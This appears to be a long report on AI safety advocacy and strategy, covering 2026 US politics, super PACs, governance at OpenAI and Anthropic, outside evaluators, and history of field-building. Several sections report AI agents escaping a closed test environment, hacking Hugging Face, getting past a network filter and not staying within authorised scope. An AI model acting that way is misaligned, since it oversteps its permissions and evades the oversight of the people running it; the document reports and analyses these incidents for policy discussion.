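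The two sides also disagree about extremists. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted on the Discord server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Leicht thinks an event like this could taint every safety organisation at once. The article suggests instead that people with nowhere to take their anger are more dangerous than people with a campaign to join, though one incident can't settle the question.

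AI safety campaigners can take some encouragement from past movements, though success may be slow. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular but raised interest in home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. British abolitionists combined work in Parliament with a mass campaign, but took 20 years to end the slave trade and about three more decades to end slavery.

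### After the attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Before these disclosures, lawmakers had heard about loss of control mostly from people predicting it.

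On 3 August, the House cybersecurity panel asked Altman for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026). A week later, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic to ask how the companies monitored agents during tests and whether the models had evaded controls, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Nineteen members also urged the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule public hearings with both chief executives. When MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* appeared, neither executive had publicly replied, and Johnson's spokesman had not answered a request for comment.

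Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* reported in September that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation. On the same day, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned in protest that week, so the attack was not senators' only concern. OpenAI answered that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report.

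Lawmakers used the attack to argue for several bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" to shut down their models. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called on Congress to hold hearings and to pass the FRONTIER Act, her oversight bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte cited the attack as a reason to give CAISI more resources. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Trump complained in August that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". Congress had passed none of these bills by the November elections.

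The administration preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. SB 1047 would also have required an external auditor, so the accord did change the companies' public position. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

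It is hard to credit the accord to any one group. The attack, the letters from Congress, calls by company staff for slower development and the approach of an election all came in the same ten weeks, and some of the signatories had been asking for coordination themselves. But this president probably would not have hosted the ceremony without the attack.

### Super PACs on both sides

By then two networks of super PACs had been fighting over AI for a year. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter oversight. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which used Public First's own number for its spending.

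| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

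The win rates, 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of which network was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI, who would have won without it. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side favored by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. These figures combine the two industries, so they can't isolate the effect of AI money.

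The Bores race in June was the clearest contest between the networks. Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, ran for a congressional seat in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary. His supporters' super PAC spent $15 million, while the other side spent $8 million, so his loss shouldn't be attributed to the opposition's spending. As with Flynn, heavy spending by people worried about AI failed to win a Democratic primary, though Bores, unlike Flynn, had a legislative record.

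Leading the Future lost some donor support over the victory. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped plans to give it another $25 million, and its only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. The candidates it backed also did not always agree with it. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation.

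Public First has allies in the new House. Wiener won a seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that one of the network's committees spent more than $1.6 million on Foushee's primary. These members will be able to draft amendments and question witnesses, which is more access than a lobbyist gets. But many of them already favoured regulation, so the money may have changed who holds a few seats more than what any politician believes.

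### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, Associated Press, 2026), mainly because of issues other than AI. *Democrats seize Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the result to the war with Iran, the cost of living and anger at the president. Rob Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that openly favours slowing AI down, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash.

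Voters were uneasy about AI, however. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds expected it to do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The public pressure for regulation that McCoy wanted now exists, though the AI safety field did not organise most of it. As Leicht expected, much of it concerns issues other than AI safety. For example, Chuck Schumer, who will probably lead the Senate majority, listed the effect of data centres on household energy bills among his priorities.

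Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes further plans for January. Trahan wants to require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and to make clear that companies can be liable when their systems cause harm. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. According to McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026), Sanders still wants to ban superintelligence, and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York wants rules on how AI companies use people's data.

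The Democrats do not have enough seats to pass most bills or override a veto on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin gives the Democrats 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) had counted 54 and 228 the day after the election, with two Senate races and 68 House races still open. Even on Wiblin's numbers, and with every Democrat voting together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override Trump.

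The first results will probably be information, because committee chairs can schedule hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. In August, members of the minority could only write letters. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their systems had acted in unintended ways. From January, such members will be able to compel companies to answer.

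Wiblin lists other routes around a veto. Congress could attach money for CAISI to the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily refuse to sign. Senators could hold up nominees whose views on AI they dislike. Some measures, such as protecting AI companies' models from Chinese theft, might attract enough Republican votes to override a veto. He doesn't think any of this would be enough to slow the race between developers, and he guesses that Congress would pass a law to slow it only after another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face.

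Opponents of a bill have an easier job because they need to stop or dilute it only once, while supporters have to win in both chambers and then avoid or override a presidential veto. A single sympathetic committee member may therefore be worth more to Leading the Future than to Public First.

### Where the people and proposals came from

When lawmakers wanted to act in August, some of what they turned to was the result of years of work by the AI safety field.

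The clearest example is the investigation of the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) covers separate reports by METR and Redwood Research. Both groups depend on people with the skills that research fellowships teach. Congress had no comparable team, so without these reports lawmakers would have had to rely more on OpenAI's account of what its agents did.

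Many of the proposals also predated the attack. Trahan was promoting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, so most of the drafting must have happened earlier. The two had also published a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal version of the strictest state laws on frontier AI and give CAISI more money and a firmer legal footing, in return for overriding many state rules. The strictest state laws include SB 53, which grew out of a bill sponsored by a safety non-profit, and CAISI began with staff from the field. The kill switches in Lieu and Moran's bill resemble the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, but the idea is so obvious that the resemblance doesn't prove anyone copied it.

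In February Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. They may have persuaded him to propose his ban, or he may have gone to see them because he already distrusted the billionaires who run AI companies.

Field-building contributed much less on the political side. The groups that publicly urged Congress in July to investigate were mostly progressive organisations such as Public Citizen and Indivisible, though the Alliance for Secure AI also signed. Hawley, Casar and the voters who worried about data centres had not come through safety fellowships. Former placement fellows may have helped write the letters or the bills, but no public record shows whether they did.

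The attack would probably have brought letters and calls for hearings even without an AI safety field, but the field's earlier work probably affected how specific they were. A representative who wanted independent testing could draw on an agency that already did some, state laws that already defined a frontier developer, and researchers who knew what to test for. This supports the argument for preparing policy proposals before anyone asks for them, and it fits Wiblin's advice that some people should draft laws now for the days after the next incident, when legislators who know little about AI will be in a hurry. But one episode can't show how much preparation was necessary, or whether funders would have done better to spend the money on lobbyists.

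### New donors and few organisations

More money is on its way, because employees of the leading AI companies stand to become very rich as the companies go public, and many of them want the government to take safety more seriously. Leicht warns in *The Flood* that they will find only a handful of advocacy organisations able to spend large sums in Washington, most of which follow much the same strategy. New donors can then either give those few organisations more than they can handle or keep their money.

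Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because it would override state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on the threat to state laws and left out what the draft would do for safety. Leicht interprets this opposition as a bet that rising public concern would bring a better deal later. Opposing the draft was also a condition of an alliance with child-safety groups, unions and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models.

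He liked the draft and admits that this affects his view. He also concedes that the draft probably wouldn't have passed. The elections have made the groups' bet look better than it did when he wrote, since Democrats can now start from a stronger text. But Trahan is one of her party's leading voices on AI policy, and her office is preparing the testing bill that many of the same groups presumably want. Less committed members may also have learned from the advertisements that proposing a compromise on AI safety is likely to get them attacked by people who care about the issue.

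Leicht wants donors to fund a wider range of organisations, including some that Republicans would regard as their own and some that would have defended the draft. The field would then depend less on a single strategy, and one group's mistake would do less damage to the others. But people who understand both politics and the technology are already scarce, and a conservative group would need some that Republican senators trust.

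## Attempts to influence AI companies

A major argument for trying to influence AI companies directly is that managers at a frontier developer can stop a training run within a day, while a bill on AI safety can take years and still be vetoed. Safety-minded people have joined AI companies as researchers, founded new ones, sat on their boards, written their internal safety policies, tested their models from outside and organised their employees.

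### The case for working with developers

*Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on how to persuade AI researchers, describes a hypothetical method that would solve the safety problem but require 10% more computing for training. Anyone could publish such a method, but people inside the companies would have to agree to the extra computing. The essay also assumes that researchers spend 49 hours on other AI work for every hour on safety. If they all moved 2% of their time to safety, the hours spent on it would roughly double. The essay presents convincing a few research leaders as the most promising approach, but these leaders may stop listening to people who campaign against their companies.

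The argument for founding a company depends on the race between developers. A careful company with a long lead can stop to test its models, but this is much harder with a rival close behind. People worried about AI helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued before ChatGPT's release that the safety movement shouldn't turn on them. According to the post, shaming developers would mostly slow the ones that responded to shame and give the lead to companies that cared less. The post also acknowledged that OpenAI's founding had probably started a race with DeepMind. Each new careful company makes it less likely that any of them will have the long lead that the argument requires.

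The other routes rely on different kinds of leverage. Directors can dismiss a chief executive. An internal policy can commit a company to limits before anyone knows which product will breach them, when it is easier to agree. Outside testers can report a fault without risking a job at the company. Employees with rare skills are expensive to replace, especially if many object at once.

Critics reply that a company will put its own interests first whenever safety requires a large sacrifice. In that case a safety team may do harm by reassuring customers, recruits and legislators while managers make the same decisions as before. Critics call this "safety-washing". The informative cases are those in which a developer gave up money, time or control for safety. Measures that also improve the product can't settle the dispute, since a company would probably adopt them anyway.

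### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board kept legal control when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors, so a board seat looked valuable to people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined the board. Helen Toner of CSET, who had once worked for him, joined in 2021, the year he left.

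On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors, including Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying without giving examples that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within three days Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them would soon have been able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed the letter, although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Toner, left the board.

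Commercial pressure best explains the reversal. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff or Microsoft stay, and they had prepared neither for the decision. Employee organising, which safety advocates tend to count on, worked against them here. The case is an imperfect test of whether a safety objection can prevail, because a law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from worry about product safety. However, Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, which makes distrust and safety concerns hard to separate.

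When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, along with about a quarter of the shares. A future board would still have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive again, but it would probably need the support of senior staff first.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. That was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. OpenAI published no schedule for providing the computing power, and outsiders had no way to check whether the team received it.

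Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The most likely explanation is that product teams wanted the same chips and the safety staff had no way to enforce the promise except by leaving. Leike's departure was a smaller loss to the field than to OpenAI, because he joined Anthropic that month to do similar work.

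Public pressure was more successful on a narrower issue that same month. Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Within a week, OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. It lost very little by dropping them, and they would have made recruiting harder if it had kept them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

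Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and listed the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before that level's protections were ready. Employees who wanted better security could therefore point to a published commitment instead of arguing from scratch.

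In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which its policy required them. It released the model the same day. The policy had produced real safeguards, at some cost, but Anthropic could comply without delaying the release.

A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, without the pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition is the best explanation for the change, although some safety staff may have agreed with it on the grounds that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. But a company is most tempted to hurry when a rival is close, and a pledge that lapses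 then gives little protection against this.

The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. Company policies of this kind have also become law in California, where SB 53 requires safety plans. A developer that weakens its plan must publish the new text and its reasons. Employees who drafted voluntary policies probably gave legislators something to copy, and their influence on the law may last longer than the pledge did.

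### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one signatory, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, who put the number of signatories at 1,386 by the autumn and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers.

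In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced a decision within days because nearly all of them threatened to leave the company. The 2026 signatories were a small minority spread across several companies, and they addressed a government, so no employer had to respond. But their request avoided the usual objection to a pause, since a government can slow every American developer at once.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had moved there from OpenAI only that summer, and had worked on pretraining rather than safety during his roughly three years at the two companies. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but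 he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Such candour is hard to describe as safety-washing, but Anthropic kept building AI despite his views, which shows how little a senior safety post guarantees.

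Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman agreed. Public pressure seems the best explanation for the timing, though Coxon was not its only source. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says his posts set off concern that earlier warnings had built up, and reports that researchers at safety non-profits quickly spread them. Some critics took the rapid spread as proof of a coordinated campaign for rules that would suit the biggest companies. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British maths olympiad team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August and gave a similar warning, but he did not become widely known.

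Anthropic went public in November and ended its first day of trading valued at $1.3 trillion. Coxon stood outside its headquarters that day while protesters demanded a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He told AFP that only political action would slow AI companies, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He had left Anthropic before all his shares vested, and after some public ridicule he promised to give the value of his OpenAI shares to safety organisations.

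### Pauses and a shelved model

AI developers will sometimes accept a delay, as two did in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This method trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

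OpenAI then reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

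Safety staff supplied some of the evidence for these decisions, but legal and commercial risk probably mattered more. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, Congress was asking questions, and few businesses would want an agent that ignores its permissions. Because the safest decision was also fairly good for business, the pauses don't show what OpenAI would do about a danger that threatened only the public.

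They were also short. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, less than eight weeks after the report that it had shelved the earlier version. The release doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or decided to tolerate it.

Later that month, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining had improved, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed perplexity, the measure it used, as a way to track the pace of progress. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A common measure would help if companies ever agreed on a speed limit. But perplexity in pretraining doesn't capture what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's agent got past the filter.

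### Outside evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The group that became METR warned at the time that it couldn't judge GPT-4 reliably without testing the final version and training the model further. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with companies as informal pilots. That clarification mattered because readers who saw METR's name in a company's document might assume METR had approved the model.

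Outside evaluators' access to AI companies' models improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, but decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to having a team of embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

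In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank regulation because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Some METR employees also have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of the companies' staff. METR disclosed these ties itself, but an accountant with similar ties would probably have to refuse the audit.

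Anthropic and OpenAI have both since started doing this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives more detail on the terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes OpenAI's terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
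| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Six METR staff, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Set separately for each assessment; Apollo has six people for four months |
| Limits | No user data, legal material or details of model architecture | METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest so far |
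| Publication | Anthropic can ask for redactions in narrow, predefined categories but can't forbid publication | Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators with a fixed task don't have an employee's freedom to look around. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, but it may never see the most serious problem if that problem is elsewhere.

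Public pressure and Anthropic's example best explain why OpenAI made the pledge. Altman matched Amodei's commitment the same day. This is some support for founding a safety-minded company, since its promises can embarrass competitors into matching them. The weaker terms came two months later, when attention had partly moved on, though OpenAI may have just wanted to start with a pilot.

The companies could keep these promises only because independent evaluators already existed. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, shows that the question of who should pay in the long run is still unsettled. An evaluator that relies on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, and one that relies on donors may not grow as fast as the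 companies it examines.

### The three dismissals

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He and Balesni said managers had objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she had once needed access to for her work.

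OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an evaluator. OpenAI did not give details, and Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes only its general appeal to trust. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI fired critics on a pretext or enforced a reasonable rule.

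The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees with modest requests: that the company keep its promise on outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and say clearly how staff may work with external organisations. A research leader at OpenAI replied that the company strongly agreed. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but the November agreement suggests that it did not. The effect on remaining staff is harder to judge, because Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an evaluator can't measure what employees withhold out of fear.

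### A company post or independent work

A researcher with one offer from a developer and another from METR or a university has to predict what would happen to their results in each place. The company job is probably better for work that needs unreleased models and that managers will want to use. One example is a monitor that stops an agent from leaving its test environment, which every developer has had a commercial reason to want since the summer of 2026. The job is less attractive for someone who mainly hopes to persuade the company to delay, since the Superalignment team didn't get the computing power it was promised and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause under close competition.

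Independent work suits a researcher whose results might embarrass a developer. Embedded evaluation has made such work more informative, although only a few people have embedded positions. Outsiders still need good contacts inside the company, and a company researcher who helps evaluators find the right records may achieve more that way than through their own papers. Korbak's dismissal shows that helping evaluators can also put a researcher's job at risk.

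The effect of taking a job at an AI company depends partly on who would take it otherwise. A large developer can usually find another strong engineer, but it may not find another who would object to a risky release. That advantage disappears if the employee can't afford to leave, which is a good reason not to depend on unvested shares.

Coxon's example is a poor reason to take a capabilities job in the hope of speaking out later. He helped train leading models for three years before he resigned, and most people who leave over safety don't reach 100 million readers.

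Anyone who joins a developer should ask for written rules on publishing, on contact with outside evaluators and on what happens to their shares if they criticise the company after leaving. SB 53 protects employees who report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to independent evaluators such as METR.

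## What happened in other fields

Most training programmes and advocacy groups in AI safety are too young to have long-run results. Funders have therefore looked at older fields, where historians can see what became of the students and ideas, and what the meetings with officials led to.

### Eight young fields

Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) describes how philanthropists tried to enlarge eight small fields of research or advocacy. He collected candidates from Open Philanthropy's earlier research, an almanac of American philanthropy and colleagues' suggestions, and favoured cases that had good published histories and resembled the AI-risk field as it looked in mid-2016. He read or skimmed more than 50 books, but he studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and he warns that his impressions of the other seven fields are more likely to be wrong.

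Bioethics is the cheapest success on his list. In the 1960s American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but they showed little interest in the questions that heart transplants and research scandals raised. Philosophers and theologians took up those questions instead. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, foundations and other funders spent $10–20 million on research centres, fellowships and workshops. When government commissions and courts wanted experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of medical schools required one by 1984.

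Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker on why bioethicists gained less influence in Europe. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies had kept their authority over medical ethics, so governments negotiated with them and bioethicists remained second-rank advisers. Preparing experts early seems to have worked so well in America because the medical societies there had not kept that authority.

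Fields usually took decades to grow. The John A. Hartford Foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million over about 30 years to build up geriatric medicine. Neoliberalism, the movement to revive free-market economics, grew from a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 to the dominant economic view in Britain and America by about 1980. It benefited from a good deal of luck, and large businesses helped fund ideas that suited them.

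Environmentalism grew mainly through small donors, and one of its greatest successes came before it had much of a lobby. In 1969, when the movement had two full-time lobbyists, Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of major projects. Environmental organisations played almost no part in passing the law, and noticed only later that it let them sue agencies over missing or inadequate assessments. By 1975 the leading groups employed 40 lobbyists.

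Muehlhauser concludes that most of the obvious methods, such as conferences, fellowships and professorships for researchers, and student clubs for advocates, have been tried and "often work". But he finds that fields differ greatly in who pays for them, how closely funders direct the work and how much outside events contribute. He gives no success rate for any method. Even for bioethics, which he thinks would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, he admits that this is hard to know.

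### The conservative legal movement

Muehlhauser relied on Steven Teles's 2008 book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* for his account of the American movement. He thought it might be the most impressive of the histories he had consulted. Tushnet (2008) notes in *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?* that Teles used interviews and conservative organisations' internal documents.

Teles begins with an example of political access achieving little. According to FindLaw's *The Successes and Failures of Political Conservatism in Legal Academia and Practice*, Richard Nixon had appointed four Supreme Court justices, including the chief justice, by the end of his first term, yet he failed to transform a liberal court. Liberal lawyers had been filling government agencies, law faculties and civil-rights groups since the New Deal, and conservatives had nothing comparable. In *Lessons from the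 Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Somin (2009) says Teles's most important finding is that voters' demand for legal change isn't enough without a supply of trained advocates, law firms and judges.

Conservatives first responded in the 1970s by founding non-profit law firms. The firms mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits and specialised by region rather than by issue. They also depended on local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when regulation favoured their own companies. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, summarises Teles's verdict on these early efforts as "mostly dismal failures".

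That verdict may be too harsh on at least one firm, the Pacific Legal Foundation. *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* (Decker, 2018) describes how lawyers from Ronald Reagan's administration in California started the firm in 1973 to defend the state against liberal lawsuits. Within a year it was suing state agencies on behalf of property owners. In 1987 it persuaded the Supreme Court to stop California's coastal regulator from demanding public access to beaches in exchange for building permits. Reagan's presidential administration also hired several lawyers from Pacific and similar firms, so these firms, founded to win cases, also trained people for government.

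The academic side of the movement did better. Economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago had begun applying economics to law in the 1940s and 1950s. From the 1970s the legal scholar Henry Manne raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and federal judges, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. He also ran a fellowship that paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows became academics.

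In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised nearly everything conservatives were doing in law. He wanted them to depend less on business, organise by issue, work near Washington and compete for law students. By the 1990s, many conservative foundations had moved their funding from the activities he criticised to groups that followed his approach. Two law firms, founded in 1989 and 1991, won more important cases than their predecessors.

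The Federalist Society grew out of a 1982 student conference at Yale, for which the organisers had a $15,000 grant, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Birth of the Federalist Society*. One of the speakers, Antonin Scalia, joined the Supreme Court four years later, but he was already an established law professor, so the society can't be credited with training him. Two of the organisers, Spencer Abraham and David McIntosh, won seats in Congress in 1994, and those twelve years are probably a better guide to how long it takes students to gain power. The society also became a regular source of federal judges and of staff for Republican administrations.

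This history supports training people before seeking important posts, since Nixon had posts to fill but lacked the people to fill them. But trained conservatives could become judges only because Republicans kept winning presidential elections, which the Federalist Society did not fund. Teles also thinks the networks were a by-product. Judges and professors came to Manne's seminars because they found them intellectually stimulating, and a programme that mainly offered contacts might have attracted fewer of them. Teles warns against copying the Federalist Society, which responded to particular weaknesses in the conservative movement, but recommends the funders' willingness to back a range of projects and listen to harsh criticism.

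### International control of the atomic bomb

The physicists who tried to prevent a nuclear arms race had expertise that the government couldn't do without, which the conservative lawyers lacked. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the physicists used it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing a crime. In September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

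The public learned of the atomic bomb in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. That autumn about thirty scientists went to Washington to lobby, and in January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer took the lead among the committee's consultants, who in March finished a detailed plan that became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

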